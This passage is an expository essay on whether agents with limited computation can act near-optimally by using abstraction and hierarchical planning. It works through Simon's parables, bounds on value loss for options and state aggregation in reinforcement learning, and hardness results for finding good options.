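# Abstraction and hierarchical planning: can agents with limited computation act near-optimally in complex worlds?

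## Simon's two blades and the reply from abstraction

Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose when they cannot list every option or work out every consequence. The American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1916–2001) developed it from the 1940s onward as an alternative to the economists' ideal of a decision maker who knows every option, can compute the consequences of each and takes the one with the highest value. Such an agent maximizes, whereas Simon thought that real people and firms satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough.

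Agents with limited computing power can also simplify. An abstraction is a simplified description of a problem that drops some distinctions so that planning takes less computation. Hierarchical planning means choosing a coarse plan first and then filling in each part separately. People rely on both when they plan a trip or a building, and designers of AI systems have used both for decades. The dispute is over how much they help. An agent that plans over a good simplification may be near-maximizing, meaning that it chooses actions whose value in the full world is close to the highest attainable there. Or simplification may lose so much value in a complex world that extra computing power only produces a better-equipped satisficer.

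Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), describes satisficing as a search that stops at the first option to reach the decision maker's aspiration level. This level rises where good options are plentiful and falls where they are scarce. Simon allowed that, in the long run, a chooser with such adjustable aspirations might do as well as an optimizer who accounts for search costs. A satisficer's choices may therefore be close to optimal or far from it, and the gap has to be measured in each case.

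### Why faster computers move only one blade

Simon (1990), in *Invariants of Human Behavior*, compared the forces that shape rational behavior to a pair of scissors, whose blades are "the structure of task environments and the computational capabilities of the actor". Simon and Allen Newell had already used the image in a 1972 passage quoted in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*. They wrote that scissors cannot cut paper without two blades, and that a theory of problem solving likewise needs an account of both the task and the agent's limits. On this view, the absolute amount of brain or hardware matters little. An ant has very limited cognitive resources, but the important question is whether they are adequate for an ant's tasks.

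Simon pointed out that if economists assume that an agent calculates perfectly, the environment fully determines its behavior, and they can predict that behavior without empirical study. When the agent's computation is limited, its behavior depends on both of Simon's blades, the structure of the environment and the agent's computational abilities.

More computing power changes only the agent's blade. A laptop can store the best move for every position in noughts and crosses, so a faster laptop plays no better. In problems of high environmental complexity, the best action depends on many facts about the world and many possible courses of action. If each further decision multiplies the courses of action by ten, a machine a thousand times faster can look only three decisions further ahead. The environment can also become more complex as computers improve. A trader's environment includes the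 other traders and their machines, so when everyone's hardware improves, the market becomes harder for each of them to predict.

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the modern version of this idea the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so an agent may lack the capacity to learn the one fixed best solution and should keep adapting an approximate one to its current situation. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) formalizes the idea by putting the agent inside its environment. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from rewards, usually treats the two as separate, so a designer can in principle make the agent bigger than the environment. The paper instead describes the environment as one unbounded computation and the agent as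 a program that runs in a finite part of it. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next color depends only on its immediate neighborhood. Despite this simple rule, the grid can simulate any computer, and therefore any agent that a computer can run.

Such an agent has finite memory by construction, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove that there are always sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot produce. For example, an agent with ten two-valued memory cells has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible internal states, so it cannot carry out any behavior that requires telling 1,025 different histories apart. Adding memory cells raises this limit, but any finite number of cells still has one.

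The proof shows that some behavior is out of reach for every embedded agent, but not that the missing behavior would be useful. A thermostat, for example, can heat a room without being able to play chess. Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent does worse if it ever stops learning, but only for agents with an unusual goal they call interactivity. Interactivity is K(future behavior) minus K(future behavior, given past behavior), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x. An agent scores high when its future behavior is complex yet predictable from its past behavior. The theorem does not cover agents with other goals, such as delivering parcels.

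Researchers disagree about how accurately anyone could simulate the world. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) places the big world hypothesis at one end of the range of views and the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues at the other. Huh and colleagues expect deep neural networks to keep converging toward a shared statistical model of reality. The two hypotheses may be compatible, because networks could all converge on a model that is still far coarser than the world. The open question would then be whether such a model is good enough to act on.

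### The safe that clicks

The reply from abstraction is that an agent need not track the whole environment if it plans over simplified states, multi-step actions and intermediate goals. Simon supplied much of this reply himself, ten years before he and Newell wrote about the scissors. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) asked how anything finite, whether evolution or a person solving a puzzle, can search through enormous numbers of possibilities.

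One of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. There are 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ combinations, and a burglar who tries them blindly will need about half of them on average, or 5 × 10¹⁹. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can solve the dials one at a time, at about 50 trials each, and open the safe after about 500.

This example allows a direct comparison of the two blades. A machine that tests a billion combinations a second would need about 1,600 years for the blind search. A machine a thousand times faster would need about nineteen months. With two more dials, even the faster machine would need about 16,000 years, but a burglar could open the twelve-dial safe in 600 trials without a machine if its dials clicked.

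The savings depend on two features of the lock. Each dial's correct setting is independent of the others, and the burglar can recognize a partial result as correct from each click. Without the clicks, the burglar would face 10²⁰ combinations again, even though the dials would still be independent. If turning one dial shifted the correct setting of those already set, a click would no longer mean that a dial is finished. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* reports that researchers who use Simon's scissors metaphor often describe both blades as constraints on judgment. The safe fits that reading poorly, because the structure of the environment makes the task easy.

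Simon generalized from the click to any sign of progress. In proving a theorem or solving a puzzle, people try paths, check whether the result looks closer to the goal, and continue or turn back. He attributed this selectivity to feedback from the paths already tried and to experience with similar problems. Experience affects who has to do the search needed to find an abstraction, because a person who inherits a good way of dividing a problem avoids the search that someone else, or some earlier attempt, required. Evolution may also do some of this work. *Reflections of the social environment in chimpanzee memory*, which draws on records of social contact among 143 chimpanzees, extends Simon's environmental blade to the evolutionary past and suggests that human memory may have adapted to the statistics of the environment.

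### Two watchmakers and a corrected sum

Simon's better-known example is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build watches of about 1,000 parts and whose customers keep telephoning. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora first builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger one, then ten of the larger ones into a watch. After an interruption, he has to redo only the assembly he was working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

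Simon compared the two watchmakers' speeds by assuming a one in a hundred chance of an interruption each time a part is added. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes only one. But Tempus loses about 20 times as much work at each interruption and needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each assembly he finishes. Simon combined these ratios as 20 × 20,000 ÷ 111 and concluded that Tempus needs roughly 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

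The sum is wrong. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a course on computer systems at MIT, credits Nancy Lynch with pointing out the error and Tom Leighton with the proper method. The trouble is the middle ratio: Simon needed the work lost per finished assembly, and he used the work lost per interruption. The correct calculation goes one part at a time. If p is the chance of an interruption, adding a part successfully takes T = 1/(1 − p) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have put together all the earlier parts. The expected number of steps for k parts is therefore

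S(k) = T + T × S(k − 1), with S(0) = 0,

which adds up to S(k) = (Tᵏ − 1)/p. With p = 0.01, Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps for a watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each of 111 assemblies, or 1,174 in all. His advantage is a factor of 1,973, about half of what Simon thought.

Because k is in the formula's exponent, Tempus's work grows exponentially with the size of the watch, whereas Hora never lets k exceed ten. Hierarchy helps Hora by reducing the unfinished work he loses to each interruption, so his advantage depends on how often the phone rings. If interruptions are ten times rarer (p = 0.001), Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,116, an advantage of only 1.5 times. If the phone never rings, Tempus needs 1,000 steps and Hora 1,110, because joining the subassemblies is extra work.

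The parable also leaves out the time spent on design. Hora already has a watch that divides into stable groups of ten, and Simon does not say how long Hora took to design it. Saltzer lists reasons for not building a system hierarchically, and the most damaging is that the correct hierarchy can be very hard to find among thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. He adds that a hierarchy may need more components, may rule out a function that someone turns out to need, and may adapt badly to new circumstances. Simon's thesis was also narrower than the moral designers tend to draw from it. He argued that complex systems that survive tend to be hierarchical, which does not assure a designer that a hierarchy chosen at the outset will be the right one.

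### Near-decomposability

Simon expected many problems in nature to resemble the clicking safe because of a general property he called near-decomposability. In a nearly decomposable system, the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact weakly with one another. His example is a building with perfectly insulating outside walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start, temperatures differ widely between cubicles. Several hours later, the cubicles within each room are at the same temperature, although the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

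Let r(i, j) be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. If we put these rates in a square table, with the cubicles listed room by room, the large ones form blocks along the diagonal. Every rate outside the blocks is smaller than some small number ε. In a system with a table of this form, each part behaves almost independently of the rest in the short run. In the long run, each part depends on the others only in aggregate, which in the building means through a room's overall temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough, so a building of fifty rooms with eight cubicles each needs 50 readings instead of 400.

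This abstraction loses very little because the walls between rooms let little heat through. Its accuracy also depends on when one uses it. In the first hour, fifty room averages are a poor guide for someone choosing a warm cubicle. Over several days, the weak heat flows between rooms, negligible at first, determine the temperature each room reaches.

Simon wrote that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all the thinkable ones, and that the smaller ε is, the fewer qualify. But he claimed that nature is full of them because most things are only weakly connected with most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis". He admitted an exception in the economy, where household consumption is strongly linked to most industries. He also saw that the evidence might be biased. Important complex systems without a hierarchy, if there are any, may escape people's observation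 and understanding, because analyzing them would take more memory and computation than anyone has. He left open whether people understand the world because it is hierarchical or find it hierarchical because they overlook the rest.

The philosopher Paul Cilliers objected that near-decomposability is too optimistic. In his view, the connections that cut across a hierarchy are part of how a complex system works and adapts, so an analyst cannot safely ignore them. Saltzer offers the World Wide Web, a chart of who knows whom on Earth, and the weather as possible examples of such systems. He thinks meteorologists model the weather hierarchically to keep the model tractable, not because the model is a good one.

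How far this objection reaches depends on the domain. But even where Simon is right about the structure, the reply from abstraction has a gap. ε measures how strongly the parts influence one another, whereas a planner cares about consequences, and a weak interaction can have serious ones. Two hospital wards may exchange very few patients, but if one of them is infectious, both wards may have to close.

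### A train journey in the language of planning

A train journey illustrates the terms that planning researchers use for the parts of an abstraction. Suppose a traveler wants to go by train from a house in Leeds to a hotel in Lyon and arrive as early as possible. Describing the trip second by second would involve millions of possible movements, so the traveler thinks of four places: Leeds, London, Paris and Lyon. Treating every position within a city as the same situation is a state abstraction. "Take the train to London" is an option, a multi-step action with a rule for where it can start (Leeds station, with a ticket), how it acts (board and stay on board) and when it stops (on arrival in London). Reaching London in time for a particular train to Paris is a subgoal, an intermediate result that the traveler pursues because it should lead to the final goal. Choosing the trains first and planning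 the walk to Leeds station later is hierarchical planning.

This simplification works well in London, where trains from Leeds arrive at King's Cross and trains to Paris leave from St Pancras next door. It fails in Paris, where trains from London arrive at the Gare du Nord but the traveler's train to Lyon leaves from the Gare de Lyon, on the other side of the city. A 25-minute change looks ample for someone already "in Paris", but it is too short to get from one station to the other.

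This is a leak, a failure caused by a dropped detail that changes which action is best. The traveler should have taken an earlier train from London, but instead misses the connection and reaches Lyon two hours late. Those two hours are the value loss, the difference in the full world between the best attainable result and the result of the plan made in the abstraction.

The four-city plan doesn't show that the change in Paris is riskier than the change in London, because it leaves out the stations. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by splitting "Paris" into two places. But a traveler who splits every city this way, to be safe, moves back toward planning second by second. The traveler therefore has to weigh the extra planning that detail requires against the harm that leaks cause, and one can write this trade-off as a formal calculation.

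### Optimal in which world

The traveler's plan was the best one available in a world of four places, which raises a conceptual difficulty for the reply from abstraction. Simon described it in his Nobel lecture, where he distinguished two ways of satisficing. A decision maker can look for a satisfactory solution in a fairly realistic model, or find the exact optimum "for a simplified world". He thought neither was better in general. So an agent that maximizes perfectly inside its abstraction is still a satisficer in Simon's terms.

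His example comes from work with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth on factories that face uncertain orders. Finding the best production plan in full generality means computing the right decision for every situation that might arise later, which is often intolerably expensive. The four assumed that every cost grows with the square of a quantity, such as the distance between stock and a target. The best rule then becomes a simple linear one, and of everything uncertain about future sales only the expected value matters. The one-period case shows why. If the factory makes q units and demand is D, the expected cost is

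E[(q − D)²] = (q − E[D])² + Var(D).

The factory cannot change the variance, so it should make exactly the average demand.

How good this is depends on the factory's actual costs. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. The optimum in the quadratic model is 50. If an unsold unit and a missing unit actually cost the same, say 1 each, then 50 is the true optimum and the value loss is zero. If a missing unit costs 9 and an unsold unit costs 1, making 50 units costs 125 on average, while making 90 costs 45. The calculation inside the abstraction is the same and correct in both cases, but in the second the factory pays nearly three times what it needs to.

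An agent can therefore be optimal inside an abstraction without being near-optimal in the full world, and only near-optimality in the full world answers the doubt about bounded agents. Simon's label "satisficing" doesn't settle whether an agent is near-optimal, because it applies to anyone who solves a simplified problem, however good the outcome. A defender of abstraction can accept the label and still maintain that the agent's results come close to a maximizer's. We can test that claim by measuring the value loss.

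The test can be hard to apply because it requires some idea of the best attainable result. For some small problems, mathematicians can prove a limit on the value loss in advance, or a computer can find the optimum for comparison. In a two-player game like poker, researchers can estimate how much a worst-case opponent would win. For a week of office work, nobody knows the optimum, so researchers usually compare against the work of a skilled professional, which may itself fall well short of the best.

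Simon had met the hardest version of this problem as a young man. In 1934–35 he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department managed together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims of the program, and neither seemed to be trying to expand their own power, but they constantly quarreled over how to divide the money between maintaining the grounds and paying people to supervise play. The solution in Simon's economics textbooks was to shift money from one use to the other until the last dollar did equal good in both. The officials could not apply it, because nobody could measure how much good a dollar did in either use. Each judged the budget by their own picture of a playground. The public works administrator saw a green space in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw a place where children played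 together with adult help.

Simon called this subgoal identification. When people cannot connect the final goal with the actions open to them, they judge decisions by subgoals that they can connect with those actions. The subgoals they adopt depend on their knowledge, experience and place in the organization, and sometimes on self-interest. He and Dearborn later gave businessmen a written case about a company and found the same pattern. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization.

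People divided both the safe problem and the playground problem into parts. With the safe, a click shows that a dial is set correctly, and the door opens when all ten are. In Milwaukee, the lawns could be perfect and the play supervision excellent while the money was poorly divided between them, because neither subgoal covered how to divide it. So an agent can achieve every one of its subgoals and still have a large value loss.

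Designers of AI systems who divide work among several language models now face the same difficulty. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's theory to such teams. It argues that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, much as a person has limited attention, so the way to make the group reliable is to design its structure rather than train each member further. It cites the watchmakers as evidence for hierarchy. Dividing a task among specialists was also one of Simon's own remedies for problems too large for one mind. The two administrators he found unable to agree on a budget worked under such a division, with one department for the grounds and another for the play.

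## A four-room gridworld: when a plan made with options is provably good

Value loss is easiest to measure in a world small enough for a computer to solve completely. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), the paper that set out the theory of options, uses a grid of four rooms. Four doorways connect the rooms in a ring, and a simulated robot has to reach a goal cell. We can compare a robot that plans from doorway to doorway with one that plans cell by cell.

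### The gridworld as a decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical description of a task in which an agent acts step by step under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the expected reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

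In the gridworld, each cell is a state and the actions are up, down, left and right. A move works with probability 2/3. Otherwise the robot goes in one of the other three directions, each with probability 1/9. If a wall blocks its way, it stays where it is. The only reward is 1 at the goal. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from there on. The highest attainable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

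V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′) ]

A planning method called value iteration solves this equation by repeated sweeps. The planner starts with a guess for the value of every cell. In each sweep, it puts its current guesses into the right-hand side and takes the results as its next guesses. If the first guesses are zero everywhere except at the goal, each sweep extends the region of correct values by one cell. After two sweeps, most cells in the four-room grid still have a value of zero.

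### Planning from doorway to doorway

An option is written as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩, where I is the set of states in which it can start, π is the policy it follows and β(s) is the probability that it stops on reaching state s. Sutton and colleagues gave the robot eight doorway options, two for each room. Each can start anywhere in its room, takes the shortest path to one of the room's two doorways while avoiding the other, and stops when the robot reaches a doorway or leaves the room. A single move such as "up" is also an option, one that always stops after one step.

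To plan with an option, the robot needs to predict where the option will end and how long it will take. One quantity covers both:

P(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵏ × Pr(option o, started in s, stops in s′ after k steps), summed over k

An option that always reaches the east doorway in five steps gets 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 for that doorway and zero for every other cell. Value iteration then works as before, except that the planner maximizes over options and P already includes the discount.

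When the goal was a doorway, the first sweep gave accurate values to every cell in the two rooms next to it, and the second sweep did so for the rest of the grid. Sutton and colleagues report that the planner then had a complete and optimal policy. Each sweep also took less computation than usual, because the planner compared only two options per cell, most with two possible outcomes, instead of four moves with four outcomes each. But the designers had supplied both the options and accurate predictions of their results, and the number of sweeps doesn't include the work of producing them.

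They then moved the goal to the middle of a room. Doorway options stop only at doorways, so planning with them alone could never completely solve the task. A learning robot using only these options could at best run between doorways and sometimes reach the goal by chance.

The remedy was to let the planner use single moves as well. For the first two sweeps, correct values spread from the goal one cell at a time. They then reached a doorway, and from the third sweep on, the doorway options spread them from room to room. By the fourth sweep the values were close to correct everywhere, whereas single moves alone would have reached only the cells within three steps of the goal. Adding options to the single moves cannot lower the best attainable value, because the robot can always ignore them. It can slow planning, though, and Sutton and colleagues cite work by Hauskrecht and others in which extra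 options slowed value iteration when the initial guesses were too high.

Let V*ₒ be the highest value attainable with a restricted set of options. If the predictions for each option are correct, the robot achieves V*ₒ on average, as planned, and its value loss is V* − V*ₒ. By contrast, a planner that merges different states can predict a value that its plan will not achieve, even if its model is a correct average over the merged states.

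### Interrupting an option early

A robot can drop an option before finishing it. Planning gives the robot Q(s, o), the value of following option o from state s to the end and then continuing with the plan. At each step, the robot can compare Q(s, o) with the value of dropping the option and choosing again, and switch if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues prove that this rule never lowers the value of any state and raises the value of every state from which the robot has some chance of switching.

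They tested the rule on a different task, in which an agent crosses an open plane in steps of length 0.01. Each of seven landmarks has an option that takes the agent straight to it from anywhere within a certain distance. An agent that went all the way to each landmark before turning to the next took 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption, it cut the corners and took 474. The optimum was 425, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 extra steps, and the resulting route was about 12% longer than the best one.

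In another of the paper's examples, a moving mass had to come to rest at position 2. One option brought it to rest at position 1, and another could take it to position 2 from anywhere beyond 0.5. The trip took more than 200 steps when the mass stopped at position 1 first, but 121 when the agent switched options before the mass stopped.

Interruption takes little extra computation, because the planner has already computed the values it needs. In the first task, the agent did not follow its plan over landmarks exactly, but it used the estimates from that plan to decide when to turn. The theorem guarantees only an improvement, and the improved policy can still be far from optimal if the options are poor. For example, interruption would not help a robot with only doorway options reach a goal in the middle of a room, because none of its options leads there.

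### How much merging states can cost

Options shorten the sequence of decisions but leave the number of states as it was. State abstraction reduces that number, and Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved limits on the harm it can do. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose a planner merges two states only if their Q* values differ by at most ε for every action. It finds the best policy for the smaller problem and then uses that policy in the full world. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the value loss from any starting state is at most

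2ε / (1 − γ)².

The proof has three parts. First, each action's value in the merged problem differs from its true value by at most ε/(1 − γ), because each step can add an error of up to ε and the discounted errors sum to at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …). Second, the planner may overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best action, each by up to that amount, so a single choice can lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) in value. Third, the planner may lose this much at every step, so the discounted losses sum to at most 2ε/(1 − γ)².

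With rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound at or above that figure guarantees nothing. This happens once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. For ε = 0.01, the numbers are:

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible value | Bound on value loss | ε at which the bound becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 8 | 0.025 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |

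With the same small error, an agent that looks about ten steps ahead therefore loses at most a fifth of the highest possible value, but for an agent that looks a hundred steps ahead, the theorem gives no useful limit on the loss. The guarantee is weakest for long-term planning, where an agent most needs abstraction.

The bound describes the worst case, in which the agent makes the most harmful mistake possible at every step. Typical losses can be far smaller. Abel and colleagues tested their method on Taxi, a standard task in which an agent drives around a grid, picks up passengers and drops them off. With γ = 0.95, merging states did not reduce performance until ε reached about 0.025, where the bound was already 20, the largest loss possible. Beyond that, performance fell sharply, and the agent earned no reward once merging removed information it needed to complete the trip. In a randomly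 generated world of 100 states, where many policies were nearly as good as the best, value declined smoothly as ε grew. A small average loss on one task is therefore weak evidence that the loss will be small on another, especially if the other task gives reward only for complete success.

The Taxi experimenters also had to solve the whole problem first to find out which states had similar Q* values, and abstraction is supposed to save that work. A planner could instead merge states that have similar rewards and transition probabilities, which it can check without solving the problem. The guarantee is then much weaker, because small errors in the probabilities can add up across all the merged states. Under a version of the bound that Taïga and colleagues later corrected and tightened, a problem with 100 merged states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 has a loss bound of about 180, although the largest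 possible loss is 10.

### Merging states and using options together

In the four-room grid, the obvious state abstraction treats each room as one state. This works badly with single moves, because the direction to the doorway depends on the cell, and a robot that must choose one direction for a whole room will usually end up against a wall. The option "go to the east doorway" can be followed from every cell in the room, so options can remove the need to tell the merged cells apart. *Value Iteration with Options and State Aggregation* (2015) reports experiments in which options and merged states helped only when the planner used both.

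Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such a combination preserves near-optimal behavior. He considered options that can start anywhere in one merged state and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. Compare each of them with an ideal option that acts optimally until the agent leaves. Abel proved that any one of four conditions is enough to limit the value loss:

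- Every merged state has an option that is nearly as valuable as the ideal one from each cell inside it, assuming optimal behavior afterwards.
- Every merged state has an option with nearly the same expected rewards and outcomes as the ideal one.
- Every merged state has an option that stops in nearly the same places after nearly the same numbers of steps. This condition applies to tasks that end with a reward at a goal.
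- For every policy that the abstraction allows, the rewards and transitions in the merged model stay close to those in the full world.

Under the first condition, if the shortfall in each merged state is at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1 out of a possible 100. This is much smaller than 200 partly because ε now measures how far an option falls short of optimal behavior, which is a more demanding standard. Longer options also lower the limit, since the agent incurs the shortfall only once per option. If every option lasts at least k steps, the same argument limits the loss to ε/(1 − γᵏ), which is about 0.1 for ten-step options.

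Abel also proved a converse: if the total loss is at most η, then from every cell the agent must have some option that loses at most η compared with the ideal one. This explains why doorway options fail when the goal is in the middle of a room. None of them is close to optimal there, so no plan built from them can be either. Giving the goal its own state and adding an option that leads to it solves the problem, much as the rail traveler had to split "Paris" into two stations.

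These theorems concern the best policy that the abstraction allows, which a learning agent still has to find. Abel ran four learning algorithms in the four-room world with each room as a single state. When each room had one option that met the first condition, every algorithm found a near-optimal policy, even with little experience. With randomly chosen options, learning failed even after a million interactions. When he added more good options per room, the algorithms did worse with the same amount of experience because they had more choices to try. They improved toward the optimum as they got more experience. He had again built the good options by solving the task in advance.

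The result extends to hierarchies with several levels. Suppose each move up a level adds at most κ of error to the value estimates and reduces the achievable value by at most ℓ because there are fewer policies to choose from. The total loss over n levels is then at most n(κ + ℓ). This bound grows linearly with the number of levels, so a tall hierarchy need not be much worse than a short one. However, Abel assumes that κ and ℓ are small at every level, and a designer has to ensure this separately.

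### The best plan a hierarchy allows, and the best plan for each part

Solving each subtask well does not guarantee solving the whole task well. Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* distinguishes two standards. A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the most reward of all the policies that the hierarchy allows. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best one for that subtask, given the policies for the smaller subtasks inside it. Neither standard guarantees the best possible policy, because the hierarchy may rule that policy out.

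In Dietterich's example, a robot starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one in as few moves as possible. Two doors lead to the right room, and the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower. The programmer divides the task into "leave the left room" and "go to the goal". If the robot is one move from the lower door and three from the upper, the quickest way to finish the first subtask is through the lower door, for a total of 1 + 6 = 7 moves. Going through the upper door takes 3 + 2 = 5. The hierarchy allows the shorter route, but a robot that optimizes each subtask separately will not take it.

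The programmer can fix this by adding a penalty of 2 for leaving by the upper door and 6 for leaving by the lower one. The best way to leave the room is then also the best way to reach the goal. But the right penalties are the distances the robot would learn by solving the other room. Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses and correcting them as the robot repeatedly solves the parts. Their method reaches the hierarchically optimal policy, but because of the repeated work, it is not always faster than solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

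Dietterich accepted the lower standard, recursive optimality, because it lets an agent solve a subtask without knowing what comes before or after, and then reuse the solution in many places. This reuse saves computation, but it can also lose value. An agent that learns the fastest way out of a room can use that route for every destination, but some destinations may be better reached through a different exit.

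A badly chosen subgoal can lengthen the route or even keep the robot from ever reaching the goal. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer defines the subtask in the right-hand room as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most cells there, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the left room, leaves it again as instructed, and repeats this forever, completing every subtask.

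### The cost of finding good options

Abel lists three things to want from an abstraction: it should be easy to find, reduce the computation needed to make decisions, and preserve near-optimal behavior. Any two are trivial to achieve, so the case for abstraction depends on achieving all three at once. An agent that keeps the full description of the world has an abstraction that takes no work to find and loses no value, but it saves no computation. One that collapses the world into a single state with a single action has an abstraction that takes no work to find and very little to use, but is generally useless. An agent that first solves the problem and then merges all states with the same best action gets a small problem and optimal behavior, but only after doing all the planning.

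In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied how hard it is to find the smallest set of options that lets value iteration finish within a given number of sweeps, and how hard it is to find the set of k options that makes it finish soonest. They considered options that each start in one particular state and stop in one particular state. Both problems are NP-hard, even in worlds without randomness. This means that an algorithm that always solved them in polynomial time would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems for which nobody knows one.

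In their proof, Jinnai and colleagues build a small world from set cover, a known NP-hard problem. Given a list of elements and some overlapping groups of them, the problem is to decide whether k groups are enough to include every element. Jinnai and colleagues make each element a starting state. From there the agent can move to any group that contains the element, then to a copy of that group, and then to the goal. Two sweeps of value iteration are too few for this three-move trip, but an option that jumps from a group straight to the goal shortens it to two steps for every element in that group. Choosing k options that make the world solvable in two sweeps is therefore the same problem as choosing k groups that cover all the elements. For elements 1 to 5 and the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, two options are needed, one from each group.

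Finding even a nearly smallest set is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for worlds without randomness can guarantee a set less than roughly log n times the size of the smallest, where n is the size of the problem. For worlds with randomness, under a somewhat stronger assumption, no such algorithm can guarantee much better than returning every candidate option. The researchers found an algorithm that achieves the log n factor in worlds without randomness, but it takes more computation than solving the original MDP.

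Solving an MDP is not itself NP-hard. Value iteration takes time polynomial in the number of states, although that number can be astronomical. Searching for the best options may therefore take far longer than solving the MDP directly. On an 11-by-11 four-room grid, exhaustive search could find the best set within ten minutes only for sets of up to four options. If 100 cells are possible starting points for options that lead to the goal, there are about 3.9 million sets of four options and 186 billion sets of eight.

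Like the bound on merging states, these results describe the worst case, and they concern the best set of options rather than one that is merely useful. In the four-room grid, the best options started close to the doorways. A simple heuristic picked nearly the same places in a few minutes and sped up planning almost as much. It looks for bottlenecks, which are states that lie on many of the shortest paths between other states. An agent can therefore settle for a good enough abstraction and still plan well, though the evidence comes from small grids, where bottlenecks are easy to see.

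### Spreading the cost over many tasks

An agent can make up for the computation needed to find its options by reusing them for years. Suppose that finding a set of options takes as much computation as planning 1,000 tasks without them, and that the options then cut the planning computation for each task by 80%. The agent breaks even after 1,250 tasks and has a net saving after that.

This reply fails in large worlds if the options must be the best possible. Jinnai and colleagues prove that finding the best set for a whole range of tasks is also NP-hard, and every known method guaranteed to find it can take exponential time. Options can't save more computation on a task than planning without them would take, and that amount grows only polynomially with the number of states. The number of tasks needed to make up for the computation used to find the options may therefore grow exponentially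 as the world gets larger.

The reply is much stronger for options that are merely good, as long as future tasks resemble past ones. Doorways are useful for almost any destination in a building. By contrast, Jinnai and colleagues' algorithms produce options that all end at the goal of one task, so they are of little use when the goal moves.

Merging states involves a similar trade-off. Even-Dar and Mansour showed in 2003 that finding the smallest state abstraction with a given limit on value loss is NP-hard. Abel avoids this problem by dividing the range of possible values into intervals of width d and merging two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. This requires comparing each pair of states only once, and the loss is at most 2d/(1 − γ)². The abstraction keeps some unnecessary detail, because two states with almost equal values stay separate if a boundary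 falls between those values. An agent can estimate such an abstraction from a sample of tasks it has already solved and, with high probability, keep near-optimal policies available for new tasks of the same kind. But Abel also found that some algorithms proven to learn efficiently lose that guarantee when they work with merged states, so an agent may take a long time to learn a good policy even when the abstraction allows one.

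Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris (2024), in *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options*, start with a fixed set of options and train a neural network to compress what the agent senses. The compressed state must retain enough information to predict where each option will lead and whether the agent can start it. They prove that simulated plans in the compressed world match the real outcomes exactly if and only if the state meets this requirement, and that the loss in value is bounded if the state meets it approximately. Because this requirement does not depend on any particular task's reward, the agent can learn the model once and use it for many goals. In tests with a simulated four-legged robot in mazes and a pinball game seen as raw pixels, agents with such a model needed less experience to plan and learn well.

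Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris preserve the value of plans made with the given options, which is V*ₒ in the four-room grid. If those options cannot reach the middle of a room, even a perfect model of them will not help the agent get there. Other researchers train neural networks to discover the options as well, including for games such as Minecraft, but Rodriguez-Sanchez and Konidaris leave the work of finding options to whoever supplies them.

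## The Tower of Hanoi: what subgoals save and when they cost more

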